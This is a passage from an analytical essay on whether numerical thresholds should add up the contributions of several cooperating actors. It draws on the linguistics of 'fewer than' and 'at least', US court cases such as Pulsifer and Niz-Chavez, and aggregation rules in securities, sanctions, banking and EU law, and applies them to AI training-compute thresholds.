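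Buccola had noticed both problems, and the thesis contains a possible reply. It replaces the largest number with the most informative one, meaning a number that makes the statement true when no other number gives a more informative true statement. If ten students frowned, so did nine, so ten is the most informative number and "less than five" sets a ceiling. If groups of three and seven each lifted a piano, neither fact follows from the other. Both numbers are then maximally informative, and only one of them has to be below five, so the grammar never produces the unwanted ceiling. The theory also covers "Between 20 and 30 potatoes can fill that sack", which is about the smallest number that will do. If 20 potatoes can fill the sack, so can 30, so the smallest number is the most informative. Zhang objects that this version still needs a blocking rule in places and special assumptions for cases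 in which nobody did anything.

Another objection concerns nouns that refer to groups. "Fewer than 4 groups of boys lifted the piano together" sets a ceiling on the number of groups, although the verb phrase describes a group action. Zhang argues that Buccola and Spector overlooked such nouns. But their rule seems to give the right result if each group counts as one member. If ten groups each lifted the piano, then any one of them did, so the number four makes no difference to the existential meaning, and the rule blocks that meaning. Similarly, "fewer than four consortia trained such a model" sets a ceiling on the number of consortia, even if "fewer than four firms together trained such a model" sets none on the number of firms.

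Zhang's theory adapts Brasoveanu's. For actions that people perform separately, such as smiling, the number is checked after everyone who did so has been collected, which makes it a ceiling. For group actions, the number is checked within the description of one group, which gives the existential reading. Zhang treats drinking 20 beers "between them" as a group action, so the sentence about firms would be existential too. But Zhang leaves open what decides the reading when a sentence contains several numbers, which would be the case for many compute thresholds that include a minimum number of actors.

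A newer proposal, in Elliott's *Mixed-polarity pluralities* (2025), needs neither blocking nor a delayed check. It treats a plural noun as a set of lists, each marking every individual "yes" or "no". For seven firms there are 128 such lists, and "fewer than five firms" keeps the 99 with at most four "yes" marks. If six firms went bankrupt, the correct list has six "yes" marks and is not among the 99, so "Fewer than five firms went bankrupt" is false. If none did, the correct list has only "no" marks and is among the 99, so the sentence is true. Elliott treats group actions separately.

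The dot experiments give some support to theories in which the grammar produces more readings than people notice. In Buccola's theory, the grammar produces the reading "at least three" for "Between three and five dots are red", and a rule then discards it. Zhang's theory never produces that reading, so the 33% rating and the slower answers need another explanation. The support is limited because Buccola doesn't try to explain why a discarded reading would still affect people.

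### When equal numbers are not equal in meaning

Buccola's piano example showed that "at most four" can differ from "fewer than five". Nouwen (2010) shows in *Two kinds of modified numerals* that the two wordings also differ in sentences with no group action. "A hexagon has fewer than 11 sides" is true but not very informative. "A hexagon has at most 10 sides" sounds wrong to people who know what a hexagon is, although six is within both limits.

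Nouwen puts "more than" and "fewer than" in class A, for expressions that compare a definite amount with a number. Class B is for expressions that set a limit on a range of possible amounts, namely "at least", "at most", "up to", "minimally" and "maximally". A speaker can say that Jasper invited fewer than 50 people and then add "43, to be precise". The same addition is odd after "maximally 50", a phrase that suggests the speaker doesn't know the exact number. *A "de-Fregean" semantics (and neo-Gricean pragmatics) for modified and unmodified numerals*, by Christopher Kennedy, explains such suggestions as inferences listeners draw when the speaker doesn't give more precise information.

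"At least" works the same way. A company that reports using "at least 10²⁵ operations" suggests that it doesn't know the exact total, while "more than 10²⁵" doesn't suggest this. In a law, "at least" need not mean that the drafter was unsure. Nouwen finds "at least" natural in statements about a range, such as "Computers of this kind have at least 512MB of memory", and a legal threshold also covers a range of cases.

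The wording of a permission can change what it allows. Nouwen notes that "John is allowed to bring fewer than 10 friends" can be followed by "But more is fine too", which would contradict "at most 10 friends". Similarly, in Blok's *Scope interactions between modals and modified numerals*, permission to take "at most two" biscuits forbids a third, but permission to take "fewer than three" does not necessarily do so. A licence that lets a developer share a model with "at most four partners" therefore rules out a fifth. If it said "fewer than five partners", it could be read as leaving open whether a fifth is allowed, although few readers would expect that.

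Requirements with "fewer than" are ambiguous as well. "John is required to read fewer than 6 books" can mean that he must not read six or more. According to Nouwen, the more natural interpretation is that the minimum he has to read is below six, and he may read as many as he likes.

"Few" is more restricted than "fewer than". Zhang reports Solt's observation that "Few boys smiled" is fine but "Few boys lifted the piano together" is not. To describe a small group that lifted the piano, English uses "a few", which sets no upper limit. "Fewer than four" can be used both to set an upper limit, like "few", and to describe a small group, like "a few".

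The wording also affects whom a later "they" refers to. A speaker can follow "Four boys smiled" by adding that perhaps others did too, but Zhang finds this addition odd after "At least four boys smiled", because the phrase already covers all the boys who smiled. In Brasoveanu's explanation, "at least" picks out the whole set before its size is compared with the number, so "they" refers to the whole set. If a rule applies when "at least three firms contribute to a model" and continues "they must report it", the natural reading is that every contributor must report, not just three of them.

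## When do courts add separate people or items together to reach a number?

Judges, unlike linguists, have to pick one reading of an ambiguous sentence and apply it. In four American disputes, none involving AI, they had to decide whether to combine separate people, lawsuits, documents or conditions, or to consider each one alone.

### Five people and one gambling business

In 1970, Congress made it a federal crime to run a gambling business above a certain size. *18 USC 1955* covers a business that breaks state law and involves "five or more persons", each of whom runs, finances, supervises or owns "all or part" of it. The business must also have operated more or less continuously for over thirty days or have taken in $2,000 in a single day. According to *United States v. Sacco*, a 1974 appeals decision, Congress was targeting syndicated gambling, which supplied organised crime with billions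 of dollars a year.

The statute punishes "whoever conducts" any part of such a business. The five-person minimum is therefore part of the definition of the business, but each participant is individually guilty. Justice Powell, writing for the Supreme Court in *Iannelli v. United States* (1975), described the statute more loosely as making it a crime for five or more people to conduct a gambling business, which sounds like one joint offence. The statute's text is a better model for rules about cooperation because it specifies separately whom to count (the people in one business) and who is responsible (anyone who runs part of it).

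Courts have defined participation broadly. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Boss* quotes an earlier decision that the five need not keep the whole operation going, and that everyone involved counts except those who only place bets. (The circuits are the federal appeals courts, most of which cover several states.) Under *United States v. J Miller Jjm*, a person conducts the business by doing anything necessary to it other than betting. Prosecutors still sometimes fall short. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Guzek* (1975), two defendants admitted being bookmakers, and a third took bets from seven people and passed them on. The seven customers didn't count, which left three participants, and the prosecution tried to reach five by bringing in others.

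The others in such cases are often bookmakers with customers of their own. A bookmaker wants roughly equal money on both sides of a match, so that the losers' stakes pay the winners. If customers bet $10,000 on Dallas and $4,000 on Pittsburgh, the bookmaker can balance the two sides by placing a $6,000 "layoff bet" on Dallas with a second bookmaker. Bookmakers also share their "lines", the terms on which they accept bets, because a customer who finds two different lines on one match can sometimes bet on both sides and win both bets.

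Defendants and prosecutors have disagreed about whether such dealings turn separate bookmakers into one business. Three bookmakers accused of dealing with a larger operation compared a layoff bet to insurance and argued that placing one did not involve them in running the other business. At another trial, the prosecution argued that nine defendants were independent in name only, because exchanging bets and lines benefited them all. The prosecution's view has had some success. The Tenth Circuit refers to bookmakers in different places who exchanged both layoff bets and line information and counted as one gambling business.

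It is less clear how much contact this takes. Records in *Sacco* showed seven layoff bets from one bookmaker to another in about a week, worth $6,570, and one bet in the other direction, which looks like a regular relationship. But the judge at the trial of the nine defendants told the jury that "one contact is enough" to make a layoff man one of the five. That test would have hardly any limit if courts applied it consistently. If A once laid off a bet with B, and B once laid off a bet with C, all three could belong to one business even if A and C had never heard of each other.

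Records of bets may not show who was placing layoff bets, because *United States v. Box* defines a layoff bet solely by the occupation and purpose of the person who places it. A $4,000 bet on a team is a layoff bet if a bookmaker places it to reduce a risk, but not if an ordinary gambler places it.

These disputes are all about who belongs to the group, not what "five or more" means. Once the group's members are known, the existential and cumulative readings of a minimum number of people give the same result. The statute's purpose supports defining the group broadly, since a syndicate could otherwise escape the statute by splitting into small bookmaking operations.

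The statute states the five-person and thirty-day requirements in separate clauses, so read literally, it might cover a business that ran for a month with three people and had five for a single afternoon. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *18.2 Illegal Gambling Business (18 U.S.C. § 1955)*, avoids this reading by referring to continuous operation by five or more people. In *United States v. Gresko*, the defendants argued that the prosecution had not proved five people were involved for thirty days. The appeals court reversed all the convictions and ordered new trials in two of the cases.

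The gambling cases support the view that legally separate actors can become one undertaking through regular dealings. They are less helpful for deciding how much of a partner's contribution to add, because a bookmaker either takes part or doesn't, so the courts never had to answer that question. AI companies also constantly buy chips, data and cloud services from one another, so a test as loose as "one contact" would merge much of the industry.

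### A hundred plaintiffs in seven lawsuits

The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 contains a similar phrase, "100 or more persons", but ties it to a proposal for a joint trial. The Act allows defendants sued by many people in a state court to move certain cases to a federal court. One such case is a "mass action", in which "claims of 100 or more persons are proposed to be tried jointly". The Act adds the claims together to test whether they total more than $5 million, but the federal court can hear only those plaintiffs whose own claims meet a separate minimum of $75,000.

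In 2006, 664 plantation workers from the Ivory Coast sued Dow Chemical and other companies in Los Angeles, alleging that a pesticide had made them sterile. Their lawyers, Metzger Law Group, split them among seven suits, the fewest that would keep each suit under 100 plaintiffs. *Tanoh*, a page on the firm's website, explains that the firm divided the workers this way to stay out of federal court.

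Dow argued that Congress had passed the Act to stop this kind of manoeuvre. The trial judge thought Dow was the one evading the law, since moving the suits "would effect an end-run around the limits Congress itself has imposed". When Dow later asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, each side worded the question to favour its own answer. Dow Chemical (2009) asked whether plaintiffs could avoid federal court by "dividing a single mass action into several, identical cases", which assumes there was a single action to divide. For the workers, Metzger, Nicholls and Zieve (2009), in *Respondents' Brief in Opposition*, asked whether it was an error to apply the Act's "unambiguous language".

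The appeals court had sided with the workers. In *Tanoh v. Dow Chemical Co*, Judge Berzon (2009) pointed out that no suit had 100 plaintiffs and that nobody had proposed to try the suits together. The Act also excludes claims "joined upon motion of a defendant", and Dow was in effect asking the court to join them. It further excludes claims that a court combines only for steps before trial, which suggested that Congress wanted a narrow category. The result was also supported by the general rules that plaintiffs may usually choose their court and that judges presume against moving cases out of state courts.

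Dow relied on *Freeman v. Blue Ridge Paper Products* (2008), a decision by another appeals court. Landowners had filed five suits against a paper mill, each covering a different six-month period. Each suit claimed less than $5 million, but together they claimed almost $25 million. The court could see no reason for dividing the suits except to avoid federal court, so it added the amounts together.

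Berzon gave two main reasons for treating the workers differently. The landowners had used the division to claim more money than one suit below the limit would have allowed, whereas each worker appeared in only one suit and gained no extra damages. The Act also has no provision on dividing a claim by time, but it deals directly with defendants who want to join separate claims.

The three companies in the opening case fall between these two precedents. They are separate parties, like the workers. But they are closer to the landowners in that each gets a model above the threshold while staying below it, which none could have done alone.

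Five years later, other plaintiffs in the same circuit lost the protection of separate suits because of their own request. More than forty suits in California concerned the painkiller propoxyphene, and those in the appeal each had fewer than 100 plaintiffs. Some of the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the state's judicial authorities to put all the suits before one judge "for all purposes", partly to avoid inconsistent judgments.

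Judge Gould (2014), writing for the majority of an eleven-judge panel in *Corber v. Xanodyne Pharmaceuticals*, held that the plaintiffs had proposed a joint trial by asking for coordination for "all purposes", which includes trial. Their worry about conflicting findings on liability also made little sense unless they wanted some form of joint trial. It didn't matter whether a joint trial would ever take place. Gould accepted that plaintiffs may keep each suit below 100 people, as the workers had, but held that they are also responsible for what they ask for afterwards. A request for coordination before trial only would probably not have counted as a proposal for a joint trial.

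Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, joined by Berzon, who wrote the *Tanoh* opinion. The petition repeatedly mentioned the exchange of evidence before trial but never used the word "trial". Judges can also decide liability without a trial. Rawlinson called the case fairly close and would have resolved the doubt in favour of the state court.

In both decisions, plaintiffs count together only if someone has proposed to try their claims together. The 664 workers had nearly identical claims against the same company, but that didn't make them a group. *Tanoh* is based mainly on the Act's wording and its list of exclusions. *Corber* is based on the same wording, but also takes into account the substance of the request as well as its form.

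The analogy to AI thresholds is weak because the Act lets the plaintiffs decide how to group themselves, and a safety regulator would have little reason to give developers the same choice. It is also weak because the workers' claims would be heard in one court or the other, while a model that falls below a compute threshold may get no review at all. The approach in *Corber*, which looked at what the parties themselves asked for, applies better to AI. If three companies sign a contract to train one model jointly, they will find it hard to argue later that they ran three separate projects.

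### Two documents and one notice

The gambling and class action cases were about how many people to count together. In *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court instead considered whether several incomplete items can make up one complete item.

People without permanent residence who face deportation can ask to stay if they have been in the United States continuously for at least ten years and meet other conditions. This period ends when the government serves "a notice to appear", which must include the charges, the time and place of the hearing, and several other details. Agusto Niz-Chavez arrived in 2005. In March 2013 he received a document with the charges, and two months later he received another with the time and place. Together they contained everything the law required. If they counted as one notice, his period had ended after about eight years.

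The Court held, by six votes to three, that they did not. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion started from the word "a", which usually goes with countable things. Someone who buys "a car" doesn't expect the chassis today and the wheels next week. Gorsuch admitted that this was only a clue, because an author can deliver "a manuscript" chapter by chapter. The majority therefore also relied on nearby provisions that refer to "the Notice to Appear" as a single document, and on the law's history. An earlier version had allowed the government to state the time and place in the main document "or otherwise", and Congress had dropped those words.

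Justice Brett Kavanaugh emphasised in his dissent that the law defines a notice to appear as "written notice" containing certain information, and does not require a single document. He compared it to a job application, which people often submit in parts. He also thought the majority's rule produced absurd results, because two documents would stop the clock if sent in one envelope but not if sent in separate envelopes on the same day.

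The majority read the requirements distributively, so each document must meet all of them alone. Kavanaugh had objected that a neighbouring rule, on people who miss their hearings, contained no "a" on which to base a single-document requirement. In *Campos-Chaves v. Garland* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the requirement to that rule, basing it on the words "the written notice".

This ruling is a poor guide to adding up computation. A partial notice lacks particular facts, such as the hearing date, but every training operation counts equally toward a total. The majority was also concerned that people who might not know English would have to piece together letters that arrived over months or years. A developer is much better able than they are to add its partners' operations to its own.

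### The Dictionary Act

The government also made an argument that could apply to almost any threshold that mentions "a person" or "a developer". Under the Dictionary Act, which sets general rules for reading federal statutes, "words importing the singular include and apply to several persons, parties, or things", unless the context indicates otherwise. The government reasoned that if "a notice" includes several notices, two documents should be enough.

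The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this with an example about banks. Suppose a law makes it a crime to vandalise "a bank". The Dictionary Act exists to stop someone who vandalises five banks from escaping the law by pointing out that five is not one. But it does not help decide whether someone who damages a stack of blocks on the site of an unfinished bank has vandalised "a bank". That depends on whether the law defines a bank to include its parts.

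The same distinction applies to amounts. If a federal law imposed duties on "a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model", the condition would be a(i) > 10²⁵, where a(i) is again one developer's operations. Under the Dictionary Act, the law would still apply when several developers each meet this condition. To cover the three companies, the law would need a different condition, a(1) + a(2) + a(3) > 10²⁵, which the Act does not create.

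A regulator could make a subtler argument by putting the law into the plural. Unlike the singular version, "developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model" can be read collectively, so that it covers the three companies together. This makes the collective reading possible, but doesn't establish that the Dictionary Act requires it. As the Court explained it, the Act only lets a singular term apply to several things of the same kind. A reason to combine partial contributions would have to come from elsewhere, such as a definition that treats partners in a joint project as one developer.

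The exception for context can also rule out a plural reading. If a rule depends on there being only one of something, such as one developer who must sign a safety report, a reader may conclude that "a developer" in that rule does not include several. The Act covers only federal statutes. California, New York and the EU have their own rules for interpreting their laws.

### Three conditions in a list

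*Pulsifer v. United States* raised the choice between joint and separate testing for conditions instead of people or documents. A federal law lets some drug offenders avoid mandatory minimum sentences if they meet five requirements. One of these depends on a points system for earlier convictions. A sentence of less than 60 days usually earns one point, a sentence of 60 days to 13 months earns two, and a longer one earns three. The defendant must "not have":

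- (A) more than four points in total, leaving out points from one-point offences;
- (B) a three-point offence; and
- (C) a violent two-point offence.

Mark Pulsifer, who faced at least 15 years in prison, had two three-point offences but no violent two-point offence. He argued that only the combination of A, B and C disqualified him. The government argued that any one of them was enough. Applied to different criminal records, the two readings give these results:

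| Earlier offences | A | B | C | Any one disqualifies | Only all three disqualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two three-point (Pulsifer) | Yes, 6 points | Yes | No | Disqualified | Eligible |
| One three-point, one violent two-point | Yes, 5 points | Yes | Yes | Disqualified | Disqualified |
| Five violent three-point | Yes, 15 points | Yes | No | Disqualified | Eligible |
| Three non-violent two-point | Yes, 6 points | No | No | Disqualified | Eligible |
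| One violent two-point | No, 2 points | No | Yes | Disqualified | Eligible |

In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government, again by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found both readings grammatical. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination, but a patient told not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before an operation must avoid all three. In the second example, the prohibition applies to each item, or "distributes", a term Kagan borrowed from grammarians. This is the same idea as the linguists' distributive reading, applied to the items in a list instead of the members of a group.

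The Court decided the case on the statute's structure and purpose. On Pulsifer's reading, condition A would make no difference, because anyone with a three-point offence and a two-point offence already has five points. His reading would also favour worse offenders, since the person in the table with five violent three-point offences would stay eligible while the person with five points in all would not.

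Gorsuch dissented and found the "all three" reading far more natural. Elsewhere in the same law, Congress had written "or" when one item on a list was enough to disqualify someone. Gorsuch also denied that condition A was useless on that reading, because some old convictions add no points to the total but might still be three-point offences. Kagan replied that an offence which adds no points is a zero-point offence. Gorsuch mentioned a survey in which the largest share of ordinary Americans understood a similar sentence in Pulsifer's way, so the Court's reading may not be the one most readers would choose. The Sentencing Commission estimated that about 66% of drug offenders would meet the requirements on Pulsifer's reading, but only 44% on the government's.

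The part of the list that nobody disputed may be more useful for AI thresholds than the part that divided the Court. Condition A adds points from different offences, while B and C each concern a single offence of a certain kind. The two sides disagreed about how some old convictions score, but not about this difference, because "more than 4 criminal history points" describes a total and "a prior 3-point offense" describes one offence. Condition A also excludes the smallest offences, so ten one-point offences count as zero. A compute rule with a similar exclusion would protect partners who contribute very little, but a project could escape the rule entirely if enough participants each stayed below the minimum.

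One defendant committed all the offences in *Pulsifer*, which limits the analogy. A law might apply only to a developer that exceeds both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. If one partner in a joint project exceeds only the first and another exceeds only the second, *Pulsifer* doesn't settle whether a court should count the partners together, so that the project meets both conditions, or separately, so that neither partner does.

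## How do other regulations add up split contributions?

The laws in these American cases gave little guidance on whether to combine people or items, so judges had to decide. Regulators in other fields have often written explicit rules for this. They add contributions together on five main grounds: the actors agreed to act together, restricted owners hold stakes in the same company, the contributions come from or benefit one person, someone has split a single undertaking, or separate activities have a combined effect.

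### Agreement: shareholders who act together

US securities law requires an investor or group of investors that acquires more than 5% of a class of registered shares to file a public report, according to the law firm Hunton. Under *§ 240.13d-5 Acquisition of securities*, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, shareholders form a group when they "agree to act together" in buying, holding, voting or selling a company's shares. If three shareholders with 2% each agree to do this, they hold 6% as a group and must report, although none of them would have to report alone. A group of two shareholders with 2.5% each holds exactly 5%, so it need not report.

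The gambling cases left open how much of a partner's contribution to add. The securities rule adds all of it, because it treats the group as acquiring every share its members own in the company, though not their shares in other companies. Suppose a pension fund has held 4% of a company for years and a hedge fund holds 1.5%. If they agree to vote together against a merger, the group holds 5.5% and has crossed the threshold without either fund buying another share.

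The agreement is difficult to prove. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) explains that shareholders can form a group without an express agreement, by agreeing informally or acting in concert, depending on the circumstances. They don't become a group merely by discussing a company's performance with each other or with its managers, but they may become one if a large shareholder tells others about a report it will soon have to file so that they will buy shares, and they then do so.

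The agreement must also concern the right activity. A trial judge found that two hedge funds with stakes in the railway company CSX had acted in concert. In *CSX v. Children's Investment Fund Management* (2011), the appeals court sent the question back because the judge hadn't specifically found that the funds formed a group to acquire CSX shares outright.

### Ownership: two blocked shareholders

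The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers sanctions. Americans generally may not do business with the people and organisations it has blocked. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests* (2014), a company also counts as blocked if one or more blocked persons own at least 50% of it, "individually or in the aggregate". In an example from OFAC, two blocked persons each own 25% of a company. The company is therefore blocked, whether or not the two owners cooperate.

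Before August 2014, OFAC used a distributive reading of its rule. Law-firm commentary on JD Supra reports that two blocked owners could then together hold half of a company without blocking it, unless one of them held 50% alone. The new guidance, which the commentary calls "a clear reversal", adds up the shares of all blocked owners. A company with two blocked owners at 25% each therefore became blocked, although neither its ownership nor the 50% threshold had changed.

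In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the same test for its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. Previously, the restrictions covered a listed organisation's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless those were listed too. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025), BIS was concerned that listed organisations could create new companies to get around the restrictions, and it had spent considerable effort adding such companies to the list one by one.

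BIS illustrates its Affiliates Rule with an example. Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%, which adds up to 50%, so C falls under the restrictions. C owns 50% of Company D, so D does too. Because C is restricted, the rule counts its whole stake in D. Multiplying the stakes along the chain would instead give A 17.5% of D and B 7.5%, a total of only 25%. If A owned 34% of C, the combined stake in C would be 49%, and neither C nor D would automatically be restricted. BIS still treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that requires further checks, and it can list such a company individually.

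The example also covers contributors that are subject to different duties, a complication that compute rules could face. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for exports to A, but it decides about exports to B case by case. Because A and B's combined share brings C under the restrictions, C gets A's stricter treatment, and would do so even if A owned the 15% and B the 35%.

Exporters must find out who owns their customers, and they are liable for a forbidden export even if they made an honest mistake. If an exporter knows that a listed organisation owns part of a customer but cannot establish how much, it must resolve the uncertainty, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence. Adding two percentages is simple, but an exporter may struggle to obtain them.

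The Affiliates Rule is not in effect in December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the two countries' trade truce. OFAC's rule still applies, so a company with restricted owners at 35% and 15% is blocked if both owners are on OFAC's blocked list. If they are only on the Entity List, their stakes alone do not currently bring the company under that list's restrictions.

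OFAC's 50 Percent Rule concerns only ownership. In its 2014 guidance, OFAC urges caution about companies that blocked persons control by means other than ownership, but it doesn't automatically block those companies except under broader rules in certain sanctions programmes. Like the affiliate clauses in AI statutes, the ownership test therefore wouldn't connect the three AI companies.

### Common beneficiary: cash deposits on one day

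American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they bring in, or pay out, more than $10,000 in total during one business day.

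The words "by or on behalf of" cover two situations, and FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives an example of each. In the first, a person deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. The money belongs to different owners, but the same person deposited it, so the bank must report $11,000. In the second, an employee of Company A deposits $6,000 in A's account and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000 in B's. The companies have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds, so the bank has concluded that they aren't independent. It therefore treats both deposits as made on behalf of one person and again reports $11,000.

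FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent persons, even if they have the same owner. Shared ownership is only a reason for a bank to look at how the businesses operate, whereas under OFAC's rule it is the whole test. The bank can set the presumption aside if, for example, the businesses have the same staff and premises, or one repeatedly pays the other's bills from its own account. Once the bank has decided that they are not independent, it should add their transactions together from then on.

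The rule also defines the period over which deposits are added together. Banks treat a weekend deposit as received on the next business day, so $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday add up to $11,000. A compute rule would need a similar provision if training paused and resumed, or if one partner finished its part before another began.

In another FinCEN ruling, a customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money transfer company and asks both to send it to the same person. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but FinCEN was told that the company knew about both. Under the wording of the aggregation rule, only the company knows enough for the two payments to count as one $14,000 transaction. A cloud provider that sells computing to only one of the three AI companies would be like one of the agents, because it couldn't work out the total from its own records.

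The $10,000 threshold, which dates from 1970, may soon change. FinCEN's director said in July that Treasury officials might take steps to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in September that the Treasury was still considering higher reporting thresholds. A higher threshold would mean fewer reports, but banks would still need a rule about which deposits to add together.

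### Purpose: one contract in several parts

Public authorities in the EU must follow common procedures when they award large contracts, so that companies from other member states can compete for them. In 2026, Directive 2014/24 applies to building works worth about €5.4 million or more. If a city builds a bridge under three contracts of €2 million each, they total €6 million, so the directive's procedures apply to all three.

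The directive's ban on splitting has two parts, and only one depends on the authority's intent. An authority may not choose a method of estimating a contract's value "with the intention" of avoiding the directive. It also may not subdivide a procurement "with the effect" of avoiding the directive, unless there are objective reasons for the division. A city that never thought about the threshold can therefore still break the ban on subdividing. When purpose is the ground for adding parts together, it usually means what the parts are for, and much less often the intent of whoever divided them.

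In *Commission v France* (C-16/98), decided in 2000 under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice explained when separate contracts count as a single project. Several groups of municipalities in the French department of Vendée had separately invited bids for work on electricity networks and street lighting. The Court held that whether the contracts formed a single project depended on the economic and technical function of the result. The work on the electricity networks was a single project because the networks were connected and together supplied the department. The street lighting work was not, because each local lighting network could function without the others.

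The Court also held that the number of public bodies awarding the contracts did not matter. This makes the case unusually relevant to cooperating groups, since most disputes about splitting involve a single authority. Other circumstances supported the Court's conclusion about the electricity work. The bodies had published similar notices at about the same time for the same area, and an organisation covering the whole department had coordinated them. The Court did not require evidence of a plan to avoid the rules.

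Dividing a project over time doesn't necessarily make its parts separate either. In *Commission v Germany* (C-574/10, 2012), the town of Niedernhausen had hired the same firm in stages to provide architectural services for renovating a public hall. The town attributed the stages to its budget. The Court still regarded the services as one contract because they had the same function throughout.

A school or another unit of a large authority can estimate its purchases separately if it decides independently what to buy and pays from its own budget. If the authority only leaves the paperwork to its local offices, it must add their purchases together. Like FinCEN's test for businesses, this rule depends on how independently the units act.

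The directive also lets an authority award building contracts of less than €1 million outside the normal procedures, provided the exempted contracts total no more than 20% of the project's value. Suppose a €10 million school consists of one contract for €7.6 million and three for €0.8 million each. The authority may exempt two of the small contracts, which total 16%, but not all three, which total 24%. In a compute rule, a cap of this kind would protect a few minor partners without the loophole of an unlimited exclusion, such as the one for one-point offences in *Pulsifer*.

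### Combined effect: forests and peat bogs

Under EU law, certain projects need an assessment of their environmental effects before authorities can approve them. For some types of project, including forestry and peat extraction, the original 1985 directive let member states decide which ones needed an assessment, and they could do this by setting thresholds. Ireland set its thresholds by area. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland was wrong to consider only a project's size, because a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. The Court also found that Ireland had not made sure that projects would be assessed when their combined effects were likely to be significant.

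The clearest example is forestry, where the Irish rules let several developers plant trees close together without any assessment, as long as each stayed within 70 hectares over three years. Three neighbours could each plant 60 hectares, creating 180 hectares of new forest, without any of them exceeding the limit. The rules did add up planting over the three years, but only for each developer separately. This was a problem because the directive was about effects on the environment, and trees have the same effects on soil and water whoever plants them.

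The Court could also point to damage already done. Ireland didn't deny that peat extraction had become mechanised and far more intensive, that bogs important for nature conservation were still being lost, or that none of these projects had undergone an assessment. In the Burren, a limestone region in the west of the country, landowners had cleared large areas for pasture without any assessment, destroying limestone pavement and archaeological remains.

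The Court held that a country may not set thresholds that exempt practically all projects of a certain type in advance, unless those projects, taken as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. It did not tell Ireland to compare 180 hectares with 70. The current directive also tells authorities to consider how a project's effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects. Authorities must judge how the effects interact, and simple addition may be a poor guide. Two small drainage projects may together destroy a bog if both are on it, but may have no combined effect worth considering if they are at opposite ends of a country.

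*Marktgemeinde Straßwalchen* (C-531/13), decided in 2015, concerned an exploratory gas well in Austria. The Court held that, when deciding whether the well needed an assessment, the authority had to take other projects into account, including projects of different types and projects outside the municipality.

Assessing combined effect can also burden contributors unevenly. An authority that considers existing and approved projects may let the first two neighbours plant their trees without an assessment and then require the third to pay for one, even though all three contribute equally to the forest.

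### What each ground requires and where it fails

The five grounds differ in the evidence they need and in the mistakes they are likely to produce.

| Ground | What someone has to prove | Whom it misses | Whom it catches by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The actors agreed, perhaps informally, to act together on the relevant matter | Actors who independently do the same thing | A long-term investor who joins others for a single vote |
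| Ownership | Restricted owners' stakes reach the set percentage | Partners who have only a contract in common | A company whose restricted owners are rivals, and its other shareholders |
| Common beneficiary | The contributions come from or benefit one person, and the bank knows it | Partners who each contribute on their own behalf | An employee who handles personal and company cash on the same day |
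| Purpose | The parts serve one function, or someone intended to avoid the rule | Separate undertakings with a large total | An authority that divided a project for budget reasons |
| Combined effect | The activities are likely to have significant effects together | Activities whose joint effects nobody can yet predict | A small developer who applies after others have built |

Ownership is the easiest ground to apply once the shareholdings are known, but it has the weakest connection to cooperation. Two owners' shares count together toward the 50% threshold even if the owners are suing each other. Combined effect is closest to the harm a regulator wants to prevent, but applying it requires a prediction, and it doesn't by itself determine who is responsible.

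The three AI companies have a contract to train the model jointly, so agreement would support adding the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that each contributes. Purpose would too, because their work produces one model. Common beneficiary is less certain. If a single customer commissioned the model, the companies are all working for that customer, but if each company receives a copy to sell, each is arguably working for itself. Combined effect would also support adding the operations, but it could lead a regulator to add the training of three unrelated models, none of which exceeds the threshold. That may make sense for a rule about electricity use or the spread of a dangerous ability, but it would make little sense for a duty to test any model above 10²⁵ operations.

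Who has to add up the contributions also depends on the grounds for combining them. Members of a shareholder group know what they have agreed, so it is reasonable to require them to report it. An exporter has to investigate who owns an unfamiliar company and bears the risk of getting it wrong. A bank adds up only the transactions it knows are connected, which is fairer to the bank, but the full total can be missed when each institution sees only part of it. Environmental authorities can usually assess the combined effect best because they receive the applications.

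Several of these regulators add a rule against evasion to their main rule for combining contributions. Under the SEC's Rule 13d-3, someone who uses certain arrangements as part of a scheme to evade the reporting requirements still counts as the owner of the shares. A federal statute also makes it a crime to split up cash transactions to evade a report. Such rules can cover cases that simple addition misses, but the authorities then have to prove that someone intended to evade the requirement, which is usually harder than proving that the contributions add up to the threshold.

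## Whose computation counts under the EU AI Act?

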